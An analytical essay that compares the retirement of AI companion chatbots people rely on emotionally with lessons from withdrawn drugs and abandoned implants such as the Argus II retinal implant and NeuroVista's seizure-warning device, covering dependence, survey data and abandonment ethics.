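# Retiring AI models that people rely on emotionally: lessons from withdrawn drugs and abandoned implants

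## What it means to depend on a drug, an implant or a chatbot

AI companies regularly retire older models, ending users' access to them, usually because newer ones have replaced them. Most users notice little, but some people treat a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and losing it can be a real loss. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Drug companies have withdrawn painkillers and psychiatric drugs while patients still relied on them, and implant makers have failed, leaving people with devices that nobody would repair. Doctors, regulators and patients have tried remedies including advance notice, gradual reduction, exceptions for people with no alternative, and continued care after the product has gone. Whether any of these would suit chatbot users depends first on what kind of dependence they have.

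### Kinds of dependence

Physical dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug, so that stopping it causes symptoms. A woman who has taken an opioid painkiller every day for a year, exactly as prescribed, may sweat, cramp and lie awake if she stops overnight, even if she never craved the drug and is glad to be rid of it. These withdrawal symptoms differ from the return of her original pain, though a patient or a hurried doctor can mistake one for the other. The usual precaution is a taper, a planned reduction of the dose in steps.

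Addiction means losing control over a habit and continuing it despite the harm it does. A gambler who keeps betting after losing the house is addicted, even though there is no drug for the body to adapt to. The woman with the painkillers is not addicted, because she has not lost control over taking them; her body has only adapted to the drug.

People who rely on an implant may have neither. Their reliance is functional. The device does a job their body cannot do, and they lose that function if it stops working. A blind person with a retinal implant has some artificial vision only as long as somebody maintains the equipment, which is why the failure of one manufacturer, Second Sight, mattered so much to its users. They need spare parts, software and a clinician who knows the device, and a taper would not help them.

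A person relies emotionally on a chatbot if they regularly use it for comfort, companionship or coping, and losing it would cause them distress or make it harder for them to function. One example is a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and stops sleeping or going out when it disappears. Researchers have found it far easier to measure this kind of use than the effects of losing the chatbot.

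The evidence so far does not show that emotional reliance on a chatbot is a form of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review led by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, which held 12 studies to strict definitions. In classic attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close, turns to that figure in distress, explores the world from that secure base and suffers on separation. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. Relying on one for reassurance is not automatically a disorder either, because problematic use requires lost control, neglect of other priorities, or persistence through conflict and harm. By those standards, the studies did not show either true attachment or a behavioral addiction. One weakness of the review is that the researchers had lost their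 original search logs and had to rebuild the set of studies, which they do not call exhaustive. Still, the review's criticism of loose vocabulary is fair, and "reliance" is a weaker claim than "addiction".

*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a Reddit community devoted to the companion app CharacterAI. Negative posts there spiked whenever the service went down, and some posters wrote of withdrawal symptoms. This is good evidence that interruptions upset some devoted users, but no evidence that their bodies had adapted to the app. People who join a forum about an app are also hardly typical of its users.

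### The parts of a companion

A user sees an AI companion as one character, but it is made of several parts, and the company that runs it can change one without changing the others.

Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. They shape its replies, including their vocabulary and jokes and how readily the model consoles or disagrees. One set of weights typically serves many users at once, and an ordinary chat does not change it. When a company switches to a newer model, the chatbot's manner changes, though the name on the screen may stay the same.

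Instructions set a chatbot's persona. The company writes some of them in a system prompt, a text placed before the user's first message that gives the chatbot a name, tone or role. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some participants got a warm ChatGPT voice and others a distant, professional one, both made from the same voice system by changing the prompt. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the full report of that trial, found empathetic responses in about 43% of the warm version's messages and 29% of the distant one's. Users also write their own instructions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a survey by Elon University researchers of Americans who use AI for social or personal purposes,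 in which 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customized its personality.

A chatbot's memory is usually stored outside the model's weights, as notes and past messages that the software adds to each new conversation. If the company deletes the notes, the chatbot sounds the same, but the user has to explain again who her sister is and what happened at work last spring.

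Safety filters are checks around the model that can block a reply or pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models, so a person who has chosen one model may, at a bad moment, get an answer from another. OpenAI also retrained its default model to encourage human contact when users say they prefer talking to AI. There are good reasons for both measures, but a user who wanted the kind of answer they were used to may feel as if their companion had been replaced overnight.

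A change to any one of these parts can feel like losing the whole. When Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users, both the heaviest voice users and a random group of voice users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. So a company that keeps the old weights but discards the memories has not kept the companion, while one that moves the persona and memories to new weights may have kept some of it, though how much is for the user to judge.

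### What retirement does technically

A company may remove a model from its app, so that ordinary users can no longer select it. It may also end access through the developer interface, which other firms' software uses to send requests to the model and receive replies. Ending this access can affect people who never had an account with the company. A small companion app may run entirely on another firm's model, and its users can lose their companion because of a decision the app's makers had no part in.

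If the developer stores a retired model's weights, engineers can run the model again, given suitable hardware and software. If the developer deletes every copy, the model is gone for good, because retraining would produce a similar model but not the same one. A developer that has published the weights can close its own service but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

*Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that retiring a model almost never means deleting it completely. Some models leave the app but keep running behind the scenes, and at least one company keeps its old models in cold storage. Someone who talked to a model every night in the app, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did before its retirement, still loses it when it is removed from the menu, though it could be restored if the weights have been kept.

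### How common emotional reliance is

The two largest studies of 2025 came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier is a prompt that makes a language model look for a sign such as affectionate language, loneliness or dependence. The team compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", meaning anyone who had ranked among a day's top 1,000 by number of voice messages. They then looked closely at about 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a small number of users, more than half of all conversations showed a given sign.

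Emotional use is concentrated in a few people, so an average over all users would hide them. This finding covers only heavy voice users of one product and doesn't give a rate for the public. Long conversations also give a classifier more chances to produce false positives. The 4,076 responses to the accompanying survey came from people who chose to click on a pop-up in the web version, although advanced voice was at first available only on phones.

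The second study, the trial with the two voices, randomly assigned each person to text, the warm voice or the distant voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Fang and colleagues analyzed 981 people who finished 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 were recruited, so fewer than four in ten completed the trial. The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot. This scale comes closer to measuring reliance, as defined here, than anything the classifiers can detect.

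Average dependence was low, 1.45 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable with other people. Unexpectedly, text users became more dependent than users of either voice for the same amount of time, and among heavy users, impersonal conversation, such as advice and explanations, was associated with greater dependence. The trial randomized the voice and the topic but not the number of minutes, so lonely people may simply have talked longer. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app, and four weeks is short compared with a relationship of several years. The questionnaires ended with the trial, so the study didn't measure how participants fared without the chatbot.

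In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It counted only signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this rate amounted to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had held, about 1.35 million of them would have shown such attachment.

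Small detection errors can badly distort rates this low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a million are truly reliant, and that the detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else, or 999 people. The published rate would be 0.18%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%, and most of the people flagged would not be reliant. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives and that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. The published rate can also be too low, because a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without typing anything that shows it that week.

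Surveys give far higher numbers, largely because their questions are different. The AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 people in Britain had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026, chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). The share is larger among people who use generative AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users had used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000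 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier than those who had not, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

All of these figures measure use, but the Elon University survey, from May 2026, also asked about loss. It classed 27% of American adults online as AI companion users, a broad category that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of this group said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. This means that between 6% and 7% of adults online expected to miss it a lot. However, people were predicting their own feelings, and the question was about losing AI altogether, whereas a retirement removes one model and leaves others. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*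 reports a similar figure, with 6.4% of 1,000 American adults in November 2025 saying they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one.

People's own accounts of how they use chatbots may be unreliable. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behavior in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Either the students didn't notice what they were doing, or the study counted ordinary friendliness as companionship. Better scales would help researchers decide which. Hartanto, a professor whose team tested an AI Attachment Scale on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, warns in Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures, researchers can't tell attachment from dependency, liking or trust.

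Our best guess is that a few percent of adults in the United States and Britain use a chatbot for comfort often enough, or value it highly enough, that losing it would matter to them. The share whose daily life would suffer is probably much smaller. None of these figures comes from following people after a model was retired.

### Why makers take products away

The reason for a withdrawal largely determines what the maker can still offer existing users. If a drug damages the heart or a chatbot feeds delusions, an exception for existing users leaves them exposed to the harm that prompted the decision. If the reason is cost, the maker could continue but prefers not to. The product may work well but earn too little, or an old model may use chips that the company wants for other work. Often the maker has a replacement ready and does not want to support two versions, and people then disagree about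 whether the new one does the same job for those who were content with the old.

A legal order prevents the maker from deciding whether to withdraw a product or make exceptions, and it may also set the date. Insolvency can close the company, leaving no staff to send notices, repair devices or keep servers running. These reasons can overlap, so a company that cites safety may also be saving money, and its users can seldom check.

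## The Argus II retinal implant and the end of its support

Second Sight Medical Products, of Los Angeles, abandoned its Argus II retinal implant in 2019 because it could not make the device profitable, and ran out of money the next year. More than 350 blind people worldwide had received the implant. Most of the public evidence about what happened to them comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), for which the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris interviewed half a dozen patients, a cofounder of the company, and eight doctors or researchers involved with it. Strickland and Harris (2022) explain in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* that they began their search for patients with old, glowing news stories about the implant, so their sample probably leans towards people for whom it had worked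 well.

### How the system worked

The Argus II was meant for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensing cells of the retina. The user wore dark glasses with a small camera, which sent video down a wire to a processing unit on the belt. That unit reduced the picture to a pattern of 60 pixels and sent it back to the glasses, which transmitted it wirelessly to an antenna on the outside of the eye. A grid of 60 electrodes on the retina then stimulated the surviving cells several times a second, and the optic nerve carried their signals to the brain. The processing unit also supplied the implant's power, so if the unit broke, the user saw nothing, even if the implant still worked.

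The Argus II gave users vision that was far from normal. They saw shades of gray that appeared and disappeared as they moved their heads, and they had to learn what the patterns meant, often over months or years of work with Second Sight's rehabilitation specialists. Terry Byland, a patient who joined Strickland and Harris (2022) in the radio interview *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, could make out people's arm and head movements and the white stripes of a crosswalk. Others struggled to see even basic shapes. Linda Kirk, who received an Argus II in 2017, found it more distracting than useful and stopped wearing it a couple of years later.

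### From approval to collapse

European regulators approved the Argus II in 2011, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in 2013. The FDA granted a humanitarian device exemption (Foundation Fighting Blindness, 2022), which is for devices that treat rare conditions and doesn't require the maker to prove effectiveness to the usual standard. Aries Arditi, a vision scientist who helped run the clinical trial, told IEEE Spectrum that Second Sight sold the device to people "relying on hope rather than proven performance". He also said the company had stopped him from publishing unflattering results. The company said it disagreed with his analysis and had discouraged him from publishing it.

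Second Sight charged around $150,000 for the device in the United States, about five times the price of other nerve-stimulating devices, and still lost money on it, according to its cofounder Robert Greenberg. The market was small. Even if all 350 implants had sold at the American price, they would have brought in less than $53 million.

On 18 July 2019 the company wrote to its patients that it was phasing out the Argus II to concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual cortex directly and might therefore help people with damaged eyes or optic nerves. It assured them that its support would not change, that it would keep "a full team of Customer Care and Vision Rehab Specialists", and that it had taken "all measures" to secure the supplies their devices needed. In a public statement reported by NS Medical Devices, the company also said it would seek approval for a new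 generation of the external equipment and planned to add more than 25 jobs that year.

A former engineer gave IEEE Spectrum a different account of the months after the letter: "We didn't really support the basic Argus after that." In February 2020 the head of implant research left, and the chief executive left soon after. On 30 March, eight months after the letter, Second Sight announced that it intended to wind down, blaming the pandemic for its failure to raise money. It laid off 80 of its 108 employees, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. Within weeks its laboratory instruments, manufacturing equipment, laptops and shelves were up for auction.

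The company did not tell its patients. Some learned of the collapse when they needed medical advice and nobody answered the phone.

### What four users lost

Barbara Campbell received her implant during the clinical trial and used it for four years on the sidewalks and subways of New York. In 2013 she was changing trains when she heard a few beeps and her artificial vision vanished. Second Sight tried to repair the system and failed. IEEE Spectrum's article opens with her story, but the end of support did not cause her loss of vision, because her implant broke six years before the phase-out, while the company was still in business. Even a financially sound manufacturer could not have promised to restore it.

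Byland is the only person to have had a Second Sight implant in each eye, an Argus I from 2004 and an Argus II from 2015. He tested equipment for the company and became one of its spokesmen. During tests in 2016 and 2017, he heard about a software upgrade that would raise his resolution about fourfold, to around 250 pixels, and in 2018 he spent five days trying out new software. After that the calls stopped, and in 2020 he learned second-hand that the company had abandoned the technology. His implants were still working in 2022, but he had no prospect of getting upgrades or repairs.

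Ross Doerr got his implant in 2019, the year of the phase-out letter, and that winter he could see the lights on Christmas trees. Early in 2020 he learned he was eligible for software upgrades. A few months later, after hearing rumors, he called his rehabilitation therapist, who told him the staff had lost their jobs and the upgrades were not coming.

Doerr then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI scan to rule out a brain stem tumor. An MRI scanner's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so the instructions tell hospitals to call Second Sight before scanning anyone who has one. Nobody at Second Sight answered the phone, so Doerr had a CT scan instead. It found nothing, but he told IEEE Spectrum that he still didn't know whether he had a tumor. He also had to call and email repeatedly before his dentist would take an X-ray. Someone who had stopped using the implant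 could have had the same problems, because the metal would still be in their eye.

Jeroen Perk, a Dutch customs investigator, had been almost completely blind since he was 19. He received his Argus II at 36, appeared in company videos skiing and shooting arrows, and wore the system for up to nine hours a day. In November 2020 his processing unit fell from his belt and shattered. Nothing was wrong with the implant in his eye, but it was useless without the unit, and Second Sight could not help him.

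### Keeping a dead device or having it removed

Nobody can repair an Argus II implant inside the eye. Once it fails permanently, the user either leaves it there or has it surgically removed (explantation). Campbell discussed removal with her doctors and decided that another operation wasn't worth the risk. Perk spent a week considering removal after his accident, though only his belt unit had broken.

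The data for deciding whether to remove an implant that no longer works are poor. In a study that the FDA required, Second Sight followed 30 patients from 2007 to 2019 and recorded 36 serious and 152 non-serious adverse events. Results for a larger group of 244 patients were more reassuring, with 83% free of serious events after two years. IEEE Spectrum read all 90 reports about the Argus II in the FDA's public database of device problems. Nearly 80% of them mentioned surgery, for reasons such as bleeding or a detached retina, but people file these reports only when something has gone wrong, and the FDA doesn't verify them. These sources all describe living with the implant, and none gives the risk of removing one that has stopped working or of leaving it in for decades.

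Benjamin Spencer, one of six participants in the trial of the Orion brain implant, said that they all thought about having the device removed while there was still money to pay for the operation. The *Information Statement* filed in 2026 by ClearOne, which plans to acquire the technology, records that surgeons removed three of the six implants after the third year of the study and another when the study ended in March 2025. At least one participant had the implant removed to have an MRI scan safely.

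Perk got his vision back with help from the Argus community in Europe. He asked for spare parts and heard from a patient who had stopped using the system and a doctor with an unused processing unit. By February 2021, about three months after the accident, he had a working refurbished system. Gislin Dagnelie of Johns Hopkins University set up a network of clinicians still treating Argus patients, and its members experimented with thermal cameras and object-recognition software. These efforts were limited because used parts run out, and even an eye doctor who knows the patient well may not know how the implant behaves in a scanner.

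After the reporters contacted Second Sight, the company wrote to users and doctors that it had a limited supply of glasses and processing units and would do its best to advise physicians remotely. Strickland said that most users, as far as she knew, had been unaware of this stock. If the company already had it in November 2020, Perk spent three months without vision while a replacement part was in storage.

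### The successor companies

Second Sight survived in a different form. Its planned merger with the French company Pixium Vision fell through in 2021, according to Koff's *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (2026). That June, Second Sight raised $57.5 million by selling shares and promised to focus on Orion. In August 2022 it merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing a drug-releasing implant. Nano Precision's shareholders took 77% of the combined business, according to MedTech Dive. The merged company took the name Vivani and put the vision technology into a subsidiary, Cortigent.

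Adam Mendelsohn, who ran Nano Precision and then Vivani, told IEEE Spectrum the day after the merger was announced that he did not yet know what the new company would owe Argus patients under their contracts. He said it would try to do what was "right from an ethical perspective". In an email, he added that the past was "simply not relevant to the new future".

According to an IEEE Spectrum follow-up reposted by StatNano (2023), Argus users could expect a steady but dwindling supply of replacement parts. Cortigent, which then had 14 staff, planned no upgrades to the retinal device. It wanted to raise $15 million through a share offering to fund Orion and a new implant to help people recover movement after a stroke, but it never completed the offering.

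By August 2026 Cortigent was down to about five employees. It had $428,000 in cash at the end of March, less than two months' spending at its recent rate, and its management reported substantial doubt that it could stay in business. On 1 July it agreed to merge with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that had sold off its own business and was also short of money. The merger was still pending when ClearOne filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 4 September. The deal depends on raising at least $10 million from investors. Koff estimates that bringing Orion to market could take ten times the sum on offer, so even a successful deal would leave Cortigent needing more money.

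There is little reporting on Argus users after 2023. It is unclear how many still use the system, how many have had it removed, or whether someone whose processing unit breaks today can get another. The National Library of Medicine's *Argus II Video Processing Unit (VPU)*, an entry in the US government's device register, lists the unit under Cortigent's name as no longer in commercial distribution.

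### What the company owed

Some of Second Sight's promises were firmer than others. Its talk of sharper vision, thermal imaging and face recognition encouraged people to have the surgery or to keep testing equipment, but that technology did not yet exist, and a reasonable patient might have discounted it. The 2019 letter is harder to excuse, because in it the company told people who already had the implant that an existing service would continue, while they were deciding how much to worry.

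Ethicists argued that the duty went beyond anything in the letter. Anders Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asked what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people, and compared the case with "bricking", in which a smart product stops working once its maker drops support. The Argus II, by contrast, kept running until something broke. Margaret McLean, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Upworthy Science that an implant maker owes more support than an ordinary consumer firm, because of the risks involved and because the user can't switch to a rival's product as a driver can change cars. This seems right to us, and Doerr's missed scan is the best argument for it. The implant affected his medical care whether or not he used it, and his doctors had to ask the company about it.

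Patients can only accept a risk that somebody has told them about. Andre Witkin of Tufts Medical Center said that clinicians had not discussed the company's possible collapse with patients because it had not crossed their minds. This weakens the argument that people who volunteer for a pioneering device accept that its maker may fail. Still, a duty to pay for decades of support might have kept the Argus II off the market, because it lost money even at $150,000, and patients like Perk had no other treatment. Perk no longer supports the company, but he said he had never regretted the implant.

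In practice, an insolvent firm cannot be made to pay. By April 2020, Second Sight had almost no staff left to keep any promises it had made, and a court order would not have changed that. Doerr had learned from other equipment for disabled people that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Harris described the legal responsibility as unclear. Byland himself was forgiving, saying that the engineers had worked hard and that everything went wrong when the funding ran out.

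We find this reply convincing for repairs and rehabilitation in the spring of 2020, but writing to some 350 people and leaving hospitals with written instructions for scanning them would have cost very little. In June 2021 the company raised $57.5 million, more than all the Argus implants could have earned at full price. Investors had bought those shares on the understanding that the money would go to Orion, and they might have objected to spending much of it on a discontinued product, but employing one person to answer doctors' questions would have used very little of it. A surer remedy would have been to set money aside while the company was still selling implants, for instance in a bond or an escrow account that its other creditors could not touch. We use this case to examine the practice of promising continued support without reserving money to provide it.

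## Brain implants removed or left without support

Argus II users kept their implants when they lost the company's help, but Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, did not keep hers. Surgeons removed her working brain implant in 2013 because NeuroVista, the Seattle company that had developed it, had run out of money. In 2019 the American company Autonomic Technologies failed, leaving more than 700 people with headache implants whose software they could no longer use.

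### The NeuroVista trial

Leggett was born with epilepsy. As an adult she had a seizure about once a week and never knew when one would come. After one fall, surgeons had to rebuild her jaw with a piece of her rib. In November 2010, when she was 49, she became one of 15 people to receive NeuroVista's device in its first human trial, at three epilepsy centers in Melbourne.

The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how the device worked. Her surgeon laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in her chest, which sent the recordings to a unit she carried. Once the system had recorded about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers could tune an algorithm to the brain activity that came before them. A red light then warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure. The device could not stop the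 seizure, but the warning gave her time to take medication, which kept her seizure-free. The device worked remarkably well for three of the ten people who completed the trial, including her.

NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then could not find more investors. The trial team let Leggett keep the implant as long as possible, and she was the last participant to give hers up. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers (quoted in the *Miami Herald*). She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. The company refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts, according to *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026), a law review article by a lawyer and a neurologist. Buying it would not have helped for long. The battery lasted three years, and nobody at the company would have been there to help if it ran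 out, a wire broke or the wound became infected.

She had no counseling afterwards. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, was the first person to ask what the device had meant to her, when he phoned in 2015, two years after the operation. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. The study gives no names, but its Patient 6 said of the device, "it was me, it became me", and the New Yorker article quotes Leggett telling Gilbert almost the same thing. She said the device had felt like an alien at first and later like a teddy bear. With it she could bathe and bake safely, and she made decisions without worrying about what might happen.

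Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed Leggett, whom they call Patient R, over six years. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, they report lasting trauma after the removal and argue that it deprived her of abilities she had gained with the device. She described switching it off as "the beginning of a mourning period". Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) quote this in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* and add that she eventually consented to the operation. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, call the same operation non-voluntary. Both descriptions are defensible, because she did consent, but if she had refused, she would soon have had a device in her head that no longer worked and no company to support it.

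This is a single case, and it is hard to tell exactly what harmed her. Leggett had depression before the trial, and Vooijs and colleagues note that such studies lacked a thorough psychological assessment before implantation. The removal also left her vulnerable to her seizures again, which would distress anyone, even if the device had not become part of who she was.

Other participants felt differently. Of the six whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed, four felt more confident or more in control with the device, one mostly ignored it, and one, Patient 3, felt she had lost control and became depressed. *Narrative Devices*, a later philosophical paper, points out that only two of the six described a change in their sense of self, but also suggests that the researchers took too narrow a view of what such a change involves. Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22 and may be one of the six,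 hated her implant. She preferred not to think of herself as ill, but its warning light flashed constantly because it correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she had never noticed. She complained, felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously, and was enormously relieved when the device was removed. Requiring every participant to keep the implant would have been as wrong for Galvin as removing it was for Leggett.

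### A headache implant without its software

Autonomic Technologies made an implanted stimulator for cluster headaches, which are repeated attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head. The company ran out of money in late 2019. The implants still worked, but more than 700 people lost the use of the software that controlled them (Russo, *Help in a technological no-man's land*, University of Basel magazine, 2025).

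One of them, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, is an electrical engineer. His stimulator makes his attacks bearable, and he has kept it working himself since the company closed, though Russo says this takes a great deal of effort. Few other patients have the professional skills to do this, and even he could lose the use of his device if it develops a fault he can't fix. According to Russo, most users' devices stopped working long ago and their severe pain returned.

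Saver and Saver explain why other engineers could not take over support for the implants. The software was the company's intellectual property, and the company would not let users adjust it, although the implants needed occasional recalibration. A failing firm has a reason to refuse, because its patents and code may be all it has left to sell to repay its creditors. Access came only after another company bought the rights and the FDA granted the device "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up promising technology. Saver and Saver present this as a solution, but Russo, writing in November 2025, still describes most users as without a working device. Perhaps access came too late for many of them, or reached only some. Neither Saver and Saver nor Russo says how many people got their pain relief back.

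A larger group faced the same uncertainty when Nuvectra, which made spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain, went bankrupt after 3,000 people had received its system.

### What counts as abandonment

Until 2024 researchers had no agreed definition of device abandonment. A group of experts began writing one after a Royal Society meeting on neural interfaces in September 2023, and published it as *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, 2024). They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, with eight combinations of terms such as "abandonment and deep brain stimulation". Only seven of the 734 articles they found dealt with the subject. The definition therefore rests mostly on the judgment of its 11 authors, who included ethicists, clinicians, engineers and two people with implants. Several of them had ties to device companies, including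 one who had founded such a company.

In general terms, they define abandonment as a failure to support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep an implant working safely. Any one of four failures can amount to abandonment:

- not telling patients, when they consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that there are none;
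- not giving reasonable support before the end of the device's labeled lifetime;
- not dealing with an immediate need, such as an infection or reprogramming, when this makes the device unsafe or less effective;
- ending a failed trial when the consent process did not cover later access to the device and the people in charge made no reasonable effort to arrange access and support for those who benefited.

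A failed trial is not in itself abandonment. Trials test whether a treatment works, and stopping is responsible if the treatment proves useless or dangerous. But Okun and colleagues say researchers must warn participants beforehand that the trial may stop, tell them when it does, and direct them to other accepted treatments. The group separately describes "shelving", in which a device succeeds in a trial but never reaches patients because of a licensing dispute or a change of business strategy. Shelving is legal even when people could have benefited from the device.

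The definition fits Autonomic Technologies well, since users with working implants lost the software they needed. NeuroVista is a harder case, although Okun and colleagues cite it as an example of how insolvency affects patients. Leggett had her implant for about three years, which was as long as its battery could last, so the company may not have cut her support short. Whether it abandoned her depends more on what she was told when she consented, and on whether anyone made a reasonable effort to help her keep the device or replace it. Refusing to sell her the device doesn't seem like a reasonable effort, although selling it without maintenance would have been poor support.

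The definition also does not specify who must act when the manufacturer no longer exists. Okun and colleagues want insurers to share the responsibility and doubt that any solution can work without them. Insurers can currently refuse to maintain a device because it is experimental, as Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*.

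### What is known about keeping and removing implants

Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 papers that bear on removing neural implants, most of them about deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes inside the brain deliver small electrical pulses. Medical complications, usually infection, came up as a reason for removal in 83 papers, faulty hardware in 44, lack of benefit in 26 and identity in only seven. These are counts of papers, not operations, and 77 of the papers were medical, so the counts reflect what doctors write about. Users' own views rarely appeared, and the reviewers had excluded case reports on four or fewer patients, where personal accounts often turn up. Only three papers defined "explantation", and in 44 the word could include repairs, new batteries or putting the system back in.

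The review shows that ending treatment can be physically dangerous. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died in intensive care when their symptoms returned violently after surgeons removed their stimulators. Two others had a similar crisis when they could not afford an emergency replacement. Removal is also expensive, averaging $12,729 per deep brain stimulator in one study.

Participants sometimes value an implant that failed in its trial. St. Jude Medical sponsored the BROADEN trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression and stopped it after six months because people receiving stimulation had not improved significantly more than the control group. Saver and Saver report that 44 participants nevertheless believed the implant had helped them and asked to keep it. The company had agreed to pay for either removal or a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further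 surgery, which some participants could not afford.

These 44 people may have been mistaken, since depression can lift by itself and hope can make a treatment seem to work. But they may also have been right. Abbott, which later bought St. Jude, told the 2025 think tank that depression had improved substantially over five years in a pooled analysis of 172 patients with electrodes in the brain area BROADEN had targeted. Abbott has a product to sell, but the analysis is a reason not to dismiss participants' accounts just because a six-month average was disappointing.

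Many participants know little about what will happen when the trial ends. Saver and Saver describe a study, without giving its sample size, in which about a third of participants could not remember any discussion of access after the trial, even a few days or weeks after giving consent. The share was about the same six months later. In another set of interviews, one man said he "did not really focus on the end" because he was hoping for relief.

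Ethics committees don't always discuss what will happen to participants' implants after a trial. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked 11 Dutch committees how they had assessed trials of these devices. Only three agreed to answer, for 29 trial protocols. They had discussed removal for eight of these and access after the trial for 12. One reason is that many of the trials tested types of stimulator that Dutch patients can get through ordinary care, so participants would not lose treatment when the study ended. The committees did discuss what would happen afterwards for both trials of brain-computer interfaces, which patients can't get that way. The other eight committees, many of which declined for lack of resources or fear of legal trouble, may well be less thorough.

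### Who owes what when a trial ends

In 2009, the American medical ethicist Joseph Fins proposed a principle of non-abandonment, under which researchers and sponsors who put an implant into someone owe that person continuing care and must pay for it. Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, agrees and argues that trial participants who benefit from their implants should be able to keep them free of charge. If an implant does the work of a body part, as an artificial heart does, Hansson gives the patient nearly the same right to it as to a natural organ, for as long as it works. Feeling that a device is part of oneself is not enough, he says, because a smartphone might then qualify. It is doubtful that Leggett's implant meets this test, because no organ gives warning of seizures, but Hansson's rule for trial participants would still cover her.

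Hansson also cites the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics. It calls for participants who still need a treatment "identified as beneficial in the trial" to have access to it afterwards. One Dutch committee used the declaration to object to a plan to remove an implant after a year. But the wording is unclear about whether the treatment has to benefit the individual or the group. The seizure device worked very well for three people out of ten, and the depression implant failed on average, though 44 people wanted to keep it. Leggett had a strong claim if individual benefit is enough, but if the treatment has to work for the group, a sponsor can end support for everyone without breaching the declaration.

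The usual reply is that participants agreed to an end date. They were adults who knew the device was experimental, and some would have accepted worse terms for a chance of relief. This reply is plainly right for some trials. In one Dutch protocol, paraplegic volunteers agreed to have electrodes for five days with no prospect of treatment, and removing the electrodes on time did not wrong them.

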